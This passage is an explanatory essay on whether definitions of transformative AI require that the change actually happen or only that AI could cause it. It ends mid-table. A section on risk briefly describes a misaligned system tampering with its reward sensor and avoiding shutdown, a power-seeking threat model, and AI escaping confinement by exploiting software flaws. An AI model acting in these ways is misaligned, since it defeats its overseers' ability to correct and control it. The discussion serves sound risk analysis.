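# Realized and potential impact in definitions of transformative AI

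## Where the term comes from and its two readings

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Grantmakers, economists and AI policy researchers use the term to discuss AI's long-run consequences, often alongside older terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which describe a machine's capabilities. Definitions of transformative AI differ on whether the AI must actually cause a change that large or only be able to.

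Suppose a company trains a system that can do the tasks in most of the world's paid jobs, without human help and at about the cost of the people who do them now. Internal tests confirm this. The directors decide that the risks are too great, so they keep the system on an isolated server, never put it to work, and delete it after ten years. The system has no effect on wages, employment or output, although a commercial release would have radically changed the economy. Was the system transformative AI?

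On the realized reading, AI counts as transformative only if the large change actually takes place, while on the potential reading it is enough that AI could cause the change. AI that could have caused the change but did not is therefore transformative only on the potential reading.

The answers differ because capability is distinct from deployment. Capability is what a system can do when given a task and stated tools and resources, and a company can measure it privately. Deployment is putting the system to use, for instance by selling it or using it in-house. People who say that a system "could" transform the economy usually assume something about deployment, such as that firms will use the system wherever it is profitable. Such an assumption is a deployment condition, and in the example it never holds.

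### Why a grantmaker wanted the term

The definition that most later writers quote comes from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained what kind of AI it had in mind in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of the organisation's main criteria for assessing a cause was importance, meaning how many people the cause affects and how deeply. It also deliberately considered extreme scenarios, including unlikely ones. In American domestic policy, the extreme cases it had discussed were reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought that some causes called for a larger scale of comparison, so he started from the most significant developments in history and asked whether anything in a given field could compare. He expected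 the answer to be no for most causes, but thought there was a serious possibility that it was yes for AI.

Karnofsky considered three existing terms, which did not serve this purpose well because they compared machines with human minds. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AGI, in the Wikipedia definition of the time, could perform any intellectual task that a human being can. High-level machine intelligence could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each term requires very broad ability, and a system might fall well short of that and still matter enormously. Karnofsky's examples include AI that speeds up science as a whole by reading the literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, and AI that accelerates one or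 two very important fields while remaining poor at much else.

He wanted a looser term that would include such cases for two reasons. First, their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. Second, his forecast depended on them. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, partly because he saw many routes to it, some of which did not involve reproducing most of what human brains do.

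This looseness concerns which abilities a system needs and leaves open whether the large change has to happen. Karnofsky's own explanation leans towards the potential reading. He wrote that transformative AI might lack many human abilities, since it need only have "sufficient ability to bring about major changes in the world", an ability the deleted system had.

### The wording of the 2016 definitions

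Karnofsky gave two definitions. Under Definition 1, which he called rough and conceptual, AI is transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The verb "precipitates" favours the realized reading because, taken literally, it describes an event, and a system that sits on a server for ten years precipitates nothing. It does not rule out the other reading, because English also uses the present tense for dispositions, so "acid that burns skin" can describe acid in a sealed bottle. The post's summary refers to "potential future AI that precipitates a transition", but "potential" there means that the AI does not exist yet and does not weaken the verb.

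Because Definition 1 leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed Definition 2. AI meets Definition 2 if it fits at least one of three descriptions, which concern AI scientists, jobs and wages, and AI-centric technology. The descriptions include both abilities and outcomes.

| Part of Definition 2 | Words that state an ability | Words that state an outcome | Does the deleted system fit? |
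|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans" | the resulting technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" as the main driver of a transition | No |
| Jobs and wages | "capable of performing tasks" that make up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages, at comparable cost | none | Yes |
| AI-centric technology | "sufficiently advanced" | "the most significant driver of a transition" | No |

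The description of AI scientists combines a condition on ability with a condition on realized impact. Karnofsky said that the systems must be able to work unaided but need not actually do so, since human scientists might make faster progress by working with them. But the technology the systems are able to develop must also go on to reshape the world, and people must come to credit it with having done so. No test on the day a system is completed could establish that. Two systems with identical abilities could be classified differently decades later because a government banned the technology that one made possible and permitted the technology that came from the other.

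Karnofsky's description of jobs and wages covers AI that can perform, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, "and/or" more than half of total world wages, at a cost in the same range as employing people. Because the year is fixed, the standard stays the same as the labour market changes. An evaluator would need a list of tasks, a measure of performance and a price, but would not need to know whether any employer had bought the system. Karnofsky added that such abilities would probably be enough for a major economic transformation, but this was a prediction about systems that meet the description, not a condition for meeting it. The description is close to a pure capability definition, one that names the tasks a system must be able to do, and how well, without mentioning effects on society.

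In a footnote to the post on Open Philanthropy's own site, Karnofsky explained that a superintelligence, an AGI or a high-level machine intelligence would fall outside Definition 2 only if it cost too much to compete with human workers. He thought the discrepancy fairly minor, since computing tends to become cheaper quickly. Even so, the cost requirement ties the definition more closely to economic use than a list of abilities alone would, because few employers would want a machine that could do every job but cost a thousand times the wage.

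The description of AI-centric technology covers uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, where AI is itself the transforming technology and not a means of inventing one. The only test given for whether the technology is "sufficiently advanced" is that it drives a transition, although the phrase sounds like a statement of ability. Karnofsky confirmed the emphasis on outcome elsewhere in the post, where he wrote that whether a dramatic leap in surveillance counted as transformative "would depend on the details of how it played out".

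The deleted system therefore satisfies Definition 2 through the description of jobs and wages alone, but fails Definition 1 on the plain sense of "precipitates". Karnofsky allowed for such cases, writing that "neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other", though he judged that anything meeting Definition 2 would quite likely meet Definition 1. That judgment is a prediction that people will deploy systems with these abilities and that large effects will follow.

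AI could also arguably precipitate the transition without matching any of the three descriptions. For example, an AI that can do only part of a physicist's work might help human physicists find a cheap and abundant source of energy, which then transforms the economy. That AI could not have done the research unaided and could not do most jobs, and the main driver of the transition would be the energy source.

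Karnofsky used Definition 2 for the rest of the post wherever his comparisons and predictions needed detail. Later writers mostly quote Definition 1, so a reader who relies on their quotations may apply his 2016 forecast to a different definition from the one he used.

Open Philanthropy later took an intermediate position in a note on the term. The note repeats the phrase with "precipitates", but a footnote explains that the impact need not have arrived by the forecast date, as long as developments in AI have more or less "locked in" its arrival. On this reading, AI is transformative once the large change is almost certain, even if most of it has yet to happen. The deleted system would still not qualify, because it did not lock in any such change.

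### Effects and capabilities in later accounts

Reference works for newcomers have not settled which reading is right. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry, a wiki page on a discussion site for researchers who work on making AI pursue the aims people intend, opens with Definition 1. It then contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence, which refer to specific capabilities, whereas transformative AI refers to the effects the AI "would have" on humanity's well-being, through the economy, state power and international security. In a blunter earlier version of the entry, the term referred to effects "and not to specific capabilities".

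The contrast fits Definition 1 but fits poorly with the rest of the page, which quotes Definition 2 in full, including both passages that begin "capable of". Under the test of jobs and wages, AI can be transformative solely because of specific capabilities. "Would have" is no more decisive than "precipitates", since it can refer to effects that will follow once the AI exists or effects that would follow if someone used it. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?*, on the introductory site AISafety.info, takes the opposite view from the wiki and groups all three terms as attempts to define milestones in capability.

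Scholarly classifications tend to match the wiki's reading. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's review of 101 definitions for 69 terms, separates terms that centre on AI's societal impact from terms that highlight critical capabilities. According to *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, an essay that builds on the review, Maas puts transformative AI in the first group. The essay itself defines transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society".

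The distinction between effect and capability is separate from the distinction between realized and potential change. A definition can describe an effect on society and still require only the ability to produce it, as "could cause an industrial revolution" does. A related EA Forum entry once referred to technology with "the potential to precipitate" a major historical transition. A single revision changed this to a development "at least as significant as" the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Both versions concern effects, but only the earlier one would include a technology that nobody ever used.

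Some later authors chose "could" on purpose. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, quoted Karnofsky's phrase but based his own definition on AI that "could lead to radical changes", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, included the word "potential" in theirs. Others switch between the two readings without saying so. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define it as a suite of algorithms that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and thereby, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. The condition "if implemented" makes this a definition of potential impact, but their next sentence quotes Karnofsky's "precipitates" as though it expressed the same idea. Yet they attribute AI's disappointing economic impact so far to slow adoption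 and the further investment that firms need to make, which implies that AI's impact can lag behind its abilities for some time.

### Misaligned systems and catastrophe

The choice of reading also matters for studying the risks of AI. Karnofsky's companion post of the same year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished misuse, where people use powerful AI to do harm, from accidents, where the AI itself behaves in ways nobody wanted. One source of accidents is a mismatch between the goal programmers have in mind and the goal they formally specify. His example is a system trained to maximise a numerical reward. If it learns well enough, it may find that the surest way to get a high score is to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being shut down. A system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend is called misaligned.

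Karnofsky thought that a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, "not for all things I would count as transformative AI". Identifying those kinds requires a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains a well-known example. In its later steps, misaligned systems look attractive enough to deploy, some seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and the problem grows until humanity as a whole loses control of its future. Each step has prerequisites, including abilities of the system, such as being able to gain power against human resistance, and facts about people, such as a company's decision to deploy a system it does not fully understand.

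Neither "precipitates a transition" nor "could precipitate a transition" specifies any of those abilities. The potential reading seems like the better starting point for a threat model because it at least concerns what a system can do. Whether it is better depends on two questions. Is "AI that could transform the world" just a capability definition in other words, or does it depend on assumptions about society that no test of the system could check? And can either reading be used to identify the abilities a misaligned system would need to cause a catastrophe?

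## The case for requiring that the change happens

The simplest argument for the realized reading is that the deleted system in the example transformed nothing. People hope for advanced AI or fear it because of what it may do to their wages, health, safety and political freedom. A definition that requires the change to happen refers to those effects directly, while one that lists abilities is connected to them only by a prediction about who will use the abilities and what will follow.

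The realized reading also avoids guessing which abilities will matter, because it can use measures such as life expectancy and income per head, which do not depend on any list of tasks. The investor Vinod Khosla, by contrast, proposed a threshold of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal object in the 2024 white paper *The Economics of Transformative AI* that the set of tasks people do shifts as machines take some of them over. They estimate that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800. A threshold tied to the tasks people currently do therefore keeps moving further away as those tasks change. One tied to the tasks of a fixed year, as Karnofsky's was to 2016, becomes less informative as people move into other work.

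Outcomes also leave public records. People who disagree about how intelligent a model is can still look up what happened to output per worker, whereas the evidence for what an unreleased system could do may consist of tests its developer ran in private.

### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser wrote Open Philanthropy's note on the term "transformative AI" because most people who encountered the definition misjudged how large a change it meant. He suspected this was partly because people who talk about a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy.

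In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a longer study published as a personal project, Muehlhauser reports that average life expectancy worldwide probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until industrialisation. Its highest point since then, up to the year 2000, was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, a gap more than seven times the whole earlier range. World GDP per head, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices, stayed between $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser also included war-making capacity among his measures of well-being, as a proxy for technological power in general, because a society that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably also mass-produce fertiliser and penicillin.

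The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars each changed these measures far less than industrialisation did. Even a universal cure for cancer would probably fall well short of that standard. Muehlhauser expected AI that could automate most human labour to have a vastly larger effect than such a cure.

Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, and his figures for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. But the measured differences are so large that better data probably wouldn't change the overall picture.

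His wording also supports the realized reading. He applied "transformative" to changes of this size, and called developments that might precipitate such a change "potential" transformative developments. Someone who adopts the realized reading can therefore still discuss AI that has not yet transformed anything.

### How economists word the definition

Economists who study transformative AI have mostly defined it by outcome. In their 2024 white paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep Karnofsky's verb, "precipitate", and explain that "transformative AI" concerns outcomes, whereas "AGI" and "human-level AI" concern the technology itself. They also say that Karnofsky requires the transition to be much faster than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but his one-sentence definition does not contain this condition. The paper lists indicators that others have proposed, including real output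 growth of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not adopt this test themselves, and they warn in a footnote that no single indicator need mark a sharp boundary.

A year later, the same three economists chose a numerical threshold. According to a summary by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, so it rises when people find better ways to use what they have. "Increases", like "precipitates", is an outcome verb. The economists' closest wording to "enables" is "facilitates", which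 they use in a sentence about how the growth might arise, for instance through new goods or production processes. The agenda's abstract uses "could" to describe how transformative AI might reshape institutions and policies, not to define it.

These thresholds are far apart, even allowing for the difference between productivity and output. If productivity had historically grown by 1 percent a year, the 2025 definition would require growth of 3 to 5 percent, while the higher threshold is 30 percent growth in output. That threshold is hard to meet in large part because it requires the change to be fast. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 78 years to become ten times larger, compared with about nine years at 30 percent. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year, so the event that gives the definition its scale would not meet the 30 percent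 threshold. An equally large change spread over a century would satisfy Karnofsky's wording but not the economists' versions.

The wording has since become less consistent. In December 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and two other editors introduced *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, a collection of essays on transformative AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they defined transformative AI as systems that "will usher in" an economic transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and added that such systems surpass the most capable humans in multiple fields. This definition requires both a realized outcome and a level of ability. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page for the collection (2025) has "could usher in" instead, so the deleted system might meet the web page's definition but not the one in the editors' introduction.

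Forbes (2026) reported a public statement, organised by the same three economists among others, that more powerful AI "could drive" a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. The signatories use "could" because they are unsure whether the transformation will happen, not because they would call AI transformative without one.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's own research practice shows a limit of the outcome definition. For a conference in September 2025, they asked other economists to assume that a technology like a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed, and to work out the consequences. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they explain it as millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times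 faster than any human. This assumption is about capability. If they had asked contributors to assume transformative AI as the 2025 agenda defines it, they would have built the large rise in productivity into the question. One contributor, Ben Jones, examined how physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption could hold back innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence, which makes sense only if that intelligence can exist without the transformation.

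### A property of the world

"AGI is not a milestone," an essay Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025, gives a deeper argument for judging AI by its actual effects. The essay is about AGI and does not set out to defend any definition of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say the atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked, and because it immediately affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI would lack both features, since no particular level of capability has special significance and the economic effects would take decades to arrive.

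The essay centres on OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a system meets this definition depends at least as much on how firms reorganise, which complementary products people invent and what the law allows as on the system itself. They call it a category error to put a system in a laboratory and test whether it outperforms people at their jobs. Part of the job of a medical researcher, for example, is to run large experiments on people, which society should not and, they expect, will not let an AI system do on its own, so the system cannot fill the role however capable it is. They think similar obstacles arise in virtually every job.

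They also write that until AI has spread everywhere, nobody will know whether a given system is even theoretically capable of automating work in the real world, because no one can build a realistic enough imitation of the world to test it in. People can therefore only meaningfully judge a system to be AGI in retrospect. If that is right, the potential reading loses much of its apparent advantage, since nobody could establish that a system "could" transform the economy much before it did.

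This claim is too strong. Evidence from trials of AI in a few hospitals or law offices can justify confidence well before AI has spread everywhere. The medical example also confuses a lack of ability with a lack of legal permission. An AI system that the law bars from running trials may still be able to run them, and someone who says that it "could" do the job may mean that it would succeed if permitted. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they make the weaker point that a laboratory score does not establish what would happen in a working economy.

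Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless find impact-based definitions of AI "not useful for practical purposes", because such definitions give no way to foresee the result of decades of slow adoption. They consider the alternatives no better. Definitions based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, are hard to test. Definitions based on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) encourage developers to build systems that score well without being useful. Their essay therefore supports half of the case for the realized reading, that transformation is a fact about the world, but they deny that a definition based on this fact could guide a decision.

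Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to risk by distinguishing capability from power. They define capability as a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as its ability to modify the environment, which depends on where people put it and what they connect it to. They illustrate the difference with Amodei's description of "powerful AI", in which proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels are capabilities, but ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions are powers that somebody has to grant. They conclude that people can keep AI under human oversight at any level of capability, and they expect business incentives, with regulation where necessary, to favour doing so.

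The distinction is useful, but the conclusion also requires that a system cannot extend its own access. If a system can find and exploit a flaw in the software that confines it, part of its power comes from its capability rather than from what people chose to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different exception, for AI that repeatedly improves AI. They concede that it might produce some abrupt effects, and they want early warning systems for it. An early warning system has to measure what AI can do before the effects arrive, so they accept that a retrospective judgment is not enough, at least for this danger.

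Writers in 2026 have disagreed about whether the arrival of AGI can be recognised at the time. Four researchers led by Eddy Chen argued in *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence had arrived by any reasonable criteria. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they took general intelligence to require breadth and depth, but not perfection. They judged present systems without waiting for economic effects, so their view conflicts with the claim that AGI can be recognised only in hindsight. It does not conflict with the realized reading of transformative AI, which requires that the change happens. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, cites similar claims that AGI is already here but adds that its transformative economic impacts are yet to come.

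In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester takes the opposite view from Narayanan and Kapoor on the label's practical value. Its analysts judged that an AI model called Astra met a definition they had published 13 months earlier, and told businesses that the label should change their plans. They described the milestone modestly, as the first of four stages and "barely competent". Helen Toner (2026), who writes on AI policy, recommends dropping the term AGI. She argues that people who expect a sudden change should name the specific development they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why. This partly answers the complaint that AGI is not actionable, since a regulator or a company can prepare for a named development before its effects appear.

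### Late verdicts

The most obvious drawback of the realized reading is that an AI may not count as transformative until long after it is introduced. Electricity and computing took decades to spread, and official statistics can take even longer to reflect such changes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recalls the "productivity J-curve" that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2021. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which the statistics largely fail to record as investment, and the measured gains appear only later. Heavy use of AI does not establish that the change has happened, either. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats adoption figures, investment and the electricity use of data centres as preconditions for a deeper change, and does not infer productivity gains from them.

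Some large changes might never show up in the usual figures. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Even if GDP were measured better, it could still miss a large change. In a worked example from *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, full automation arrives together with a new good, and GDP then grows by only 1.5 percent a year. Such an economy would fail every growth threshold mentioned so far, despite being fully automated.

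A defender of the realized reading can answer the measurement problem by using several indicators, as Muehlhauser did and as the 2024 white paper recommends. The problem of lateness is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on what the definition is for. A historian loses nothing by waiting. A forecaster can use a future event as a target today, just as people forecast elections before anyone votes. A regulator who needs to know when to act is much worse off, and if the change were a catastrophe, confirmation would come too late to be useful.

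### Assigning credit

"Precipitates" requires AI to be a cause of the change, and large historical changes have many causes. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the rise in his six measures, but he called this "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". If historians cannot settle the cause with two centuries of hindsight, economists may struggle to show that AI, rather than cheaper energy or better government, caused a future boom. In their white paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest developing methods to isolate AI's contribution to growth, in effect acknowledging that the problem is open.

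A critic could argue that existing software already qualifies. By Muehlhauser's figures, world GDP per head rose almost tenfold between 1900 and 2000, a much larger proportional increase than between 1800 and 1850. Much of the growth since the mid-twentieth century could not have happened without computers. If a technology can "precipitate a transition" just by being necessary for very large growth, then ordinary software has arguably done so, and the term no longer identifies anything new.

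The natural reply is that computers helped to continue the transition that began around 1800 rather than starting a new one. Muehlhauser's curves show a single rise since then. A threshold for the growth rate makes this reply more precise, since software would have to multiply growth several times over, not just sustain it. This rules out past software, but it does not settle how much of a future acceleration must be due to AI. Suppose growth quintuples while AI's share of the economy stays the same, and AI is one of four or five inputs essential to the boom. Neither the economists' definitions nor Karnofsky's determines whether AI would then count as transformative.

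The potential reading also has this difficulty, because anyone who says that AI "could cause" a transition needs to know what it takes to cause one. Only a definition that does not mention effects on society avoids it.

### Systems that people hold back

Under the realized reading, a dangerous system that people successfully contain is never transformative AI. This is awkward for an organisation that funds work on risk, because if every containment effort succeeded, it would have spent years paying for work on a kind of AI that, under this definition, never existed.

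The objection covers fewer cases than it seems to, because a system can change the world without anyone using it, provided that people know about it. Narayanan and Kapoor credit nuclear weapons with a long-term transformation of geopolitics, and that transformation continued through decades in which no state used one in war. If governments rewrote their treaties and military plans because a company had such a system locked away, the large change might still happen. The deleted system in the example doesn't meet the requirement because, besides going unused, it had no effect.

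In such cases, the defender can say that "transformative" is the wrong word. The contained system was capable and perhaps dangerous, and either description justifies spending money on it without claiming that it changed anything. Muehlhauser's "potential transformative development" would also fit. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it accepts that work on prevention needs a second category, defined by what a system could do. The realized reading then describes what the funder ultimately cares about, and the second category identifies the systems the funder should spend money on.

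### Locking in the change

If a definition requires that the change happens, AI can be judged transformative only late. Muehlhauser's footnote about "locked in" impact in the Open Philanthropy note offers a solution, because counting locked-in impact allows the judgment to be made decades before the change is complete. He compares this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution "may have been essentially guaranteed" although most of them still lay ahead.

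Muehlhauser's own measures suggest that no one in 1810 could have recognised this. He dates the bend in most of the curves to between 1800 and 1880. World GDP per head was still within its ancient range in 1800 and had only reached 300 by 1850. It had also fluctuated somewhat over the preceding eighteen centuries, so a well-informed observer who noticed an upswing in 1810 would have had good reason to expect it to fade, as earlier ones had. Life expectancy began to rise in the early nineteenth century only in the countries that industrialised first.

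Evidence from England alone would also have been confusing. A study described by LSE (2022) found that rising material living standards during early industrialisation did not necessarily bring better health or shorter working hours. An observer tracking wages and another tracking workers' health could have reached opposite conclusions about where the country was heading.

The observer could have looked at causes instead of outcomes and pointed to steam engines and cotton mills, but machines alone would not have justified confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that if steam power were sufficient, the Roman Empire would have had the industrial revolution. The observer would also have needed to know that British institutions, markets and politics would let the machines spread, and that no war or change of policy would stop them. Even now, "guaranteed by 1810" is a claim about what would have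 happened if later events had gone differently. Nobody can test that claim, so Muehlhauser's "may have been" is suitably cautious.

Observers of AI have better statistics than anyone had in 1810, and they can also consult financial markets. The 2024 white paper lists share prices and interest rates among its indicators because they reflect what investors expect. A sharp rise in long-term interest rates might show that investors expect a large change, but their expectation is still a forecast and could be wrong. Some economists are doubtful of long-range forecasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years and was sceptical of longer-range predictions about research productivity. An economist with the same limit in 1810 would have stopped at 1820, before most of the evidence appeared.

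If one company holds the only copy of a system, its directors can still delete it, so nothing is locked in. If thousands of firms depend on similar systems, and copies are stored in many countries beyond the reach of any one government, it is much more plausible that nobody could stop the change. Yet an observer who declared the change locked in at that point would be judging that the systems are capable enough to cause a change of that size and that people will keep using them widely enough for it to happen. Only the change itself could confirm both judgments. Under the locked-in reading, historians could therefore give transformative AI an earlier date, but nobody at the time could know that the date had passed.

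## The case for requiring only that AI could cause the change

Suppose a law bans releasing transformative AI without a licence. Under the realized reading, the law would not apply before release, when officials need it, because an unreleased system has not transformed anything. If officials refused a licence and the system was never released, it would never become transformative, so they would have had no legal basis for refusing. A drafter could fix this by writing "AI that would be transformative if released", but that wording adopts the potential reading.

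Funders also have to decide how to spend money on AI years or decades before it causes the change they are planning for. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that the organisation wanted to anticipate the transition and help it go better. If there was a good case that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years, she said, Open Philanthropy might well know which institutions would build it and could support quite specific work. If there was no plausible way for it to arrive within 30 years, slower efforts such as working with high-school students would become more attractive.

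The potential reading also keeps a system's classification separate from what people decide to do with it. If an employee copies the system in the example the night before the directors delete it, and sells the copy to firms around the world, the theft turns the software into transformative AI on the realized reading, even though its code hasn't changed. But the company's head of security should have guarded the system just as carefully before the theft as they would later wish they had, because of what it could do in other people's hands.

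Muehlhauser's phrase "potential transformative development" would also describe what the security chief was guarding. Ordinary English does not settle which label is right, since we call dynamite explosive before anyone lights it but call a battle decisive only if it decides something. The better argument for the potential reading is that regulators, funders and security staff deal with systems before their effects arrive, so they will most often use a term for those systems.

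Requiring only that AI could cause the change also lets forecasters estimate separately when AI will be able to cause it and how long the change will take after that. Convergence Analysis, a research group whose scenario-planning essay defines transformative AI as AI that "causes" society-wide change, itself distinguishes the date of development from the date of transformation. Under its definition, however, people could identify the date of development only after society had changed. The distinction is much easier to use if AI can count as transformative on the day its developer finishes it.

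### Three levels of potential

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone developed this reading in more detail than most. They worried that people used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Consultants and government officials were already saying that AI was transforming finance or American life, although such changes fell far short of an industrial revolution.

They took as the common core of all transformative change that it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it once it has occurred, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this condition because removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that many people would die. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone then distinguished changes by breadth, or how many areas of life they affect, and by extremity, or how large they are for their time. This gave them three levels:

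- Narrowly transformative AI has the potential to cause practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical analogue is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI has the potential to cause practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society. One sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy. The analogues are electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are general purpose technologies: they have many uses and help people to make advances in other fields.
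- Radically transformative AI meets the conditions for transformative AI, and its potential effects are extreme enough to radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible. The analogues are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Only radically transformative AI matches the scale in Karnofsky's definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that electricity did not by itself raise measures of well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did, so AI with the potential of electricity would be transformative in their sense but not in his. This difference is easy to miss because both definitions use the same term. Convergence Analysis, for example, quotes their definition of plain transformative AI next to Karnofsky's and introduces the second with "similarly".

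No single technology is an analogue for radically transformative AI. Steam power is a candidate, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any one invention had changed the world that much. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon*, the steam engine added 0.2 percent a year to productivity growth for 20 years, then 0.38 percent a year for another 20 in the mid-nineteenth century. Large transitions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other changes in society. AI may be unusual because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. This affects definitions based on what AI "could" do, because ten systems might transform the economy together even if none of them could do so alone. Such a definition therefore has to specify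 whether it applies to one system or to several together.

### Why "potential"?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say they include "potential" in each level because nobody can know for certain in advance whether a type of AI will cause a given amount of change. This is true, but it is a weak reason to define the levels by potential impact. If the definition required the change to happen, forecasters could still account for the uncertainty by giving a probability that it would.

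The reason also mixes two meanings of "could". "It could rain tomorrow" expresses the speaker's uncertainty, whereas "this car could reach 200 kilometres an hour" describes what the car is able to do, even if its owner never leaves the city. Uncertainty about the future supports only the first kind of statement. Once the directors have deleted every copy of their system, everyone can be certain that it will not transform the economy. If "potential" expressed uncertainty, the system would have lost its potential at that moment, but if "potential" means ability, the system was transformative for all ten years.

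Another passage in their paper supports the ability sense better. They write that widespread surveillance was already possible for anyone with enough funding, and appeared able to permanently change how authoritarian governments suppress dissent. Whether this happened depended more on politics than on technology. When the technology already exists and only its use is uncertain, someone who wants to prepare for the consequences has good reason to classify it now.

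If AI only has to be capable of causing the change, narrowly transformative AI may already have existed when Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined it. They thought that wider use of the AI of their time, without any technical advance, could plausibly be narrowly transformative, through surveillance or autonomous weapons such as drone swarms. They saw including such systems as a merit, because it draws attention to irreversible changes that could come long before human-level AI.

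### How other authors word it

Dafoe's 2018 definition, AI that "could lead to" radical changes, allows both meanings of "could". In 2019 Zhang and Dafoe described advanced AI systems whose long-term impacts "may be" as profound as the industrial revolution, wording that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote when comparing definitions. "May be" expresses uncertainty, so someone who became sure that every government would ban such systems should stop saying that their impacts may be profound, even though the systems would be just as capable.

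Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) defines transformative AI only by what it is able to do, as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The definition no longer mentions the industrial revolution. To make it specific, Karnofsky focused on PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such a system might learn a subject from textbooks and homework as effectively as a person does, then ask new questions, analyse data and write papers that extend it.

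PASTA, as Karnofsky described it in 2021, resembles the AI scientists in his 2016 post, but the 2016 description also required that people eventually credit the resulting technology with driving a transition. In a summary of the series on his blog, Cold Takes, he says that AI that automates scientific advancement could cause an explosion in productivity. A system could qualify as PASTA even if this prediction failed.

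Two more definitions state the conditions under which AI would cause the change. The Direct Approach, a forecasting framework from the research group Epoch, includes the condition "if deployed widely", as quoted by Convergence Analysis. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) assumes that people use the AI wherever it would be profitable.

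| Definition | Words that link AI to the change | Stated deployment condition | Size of the change | Does the deleted system qualify? |
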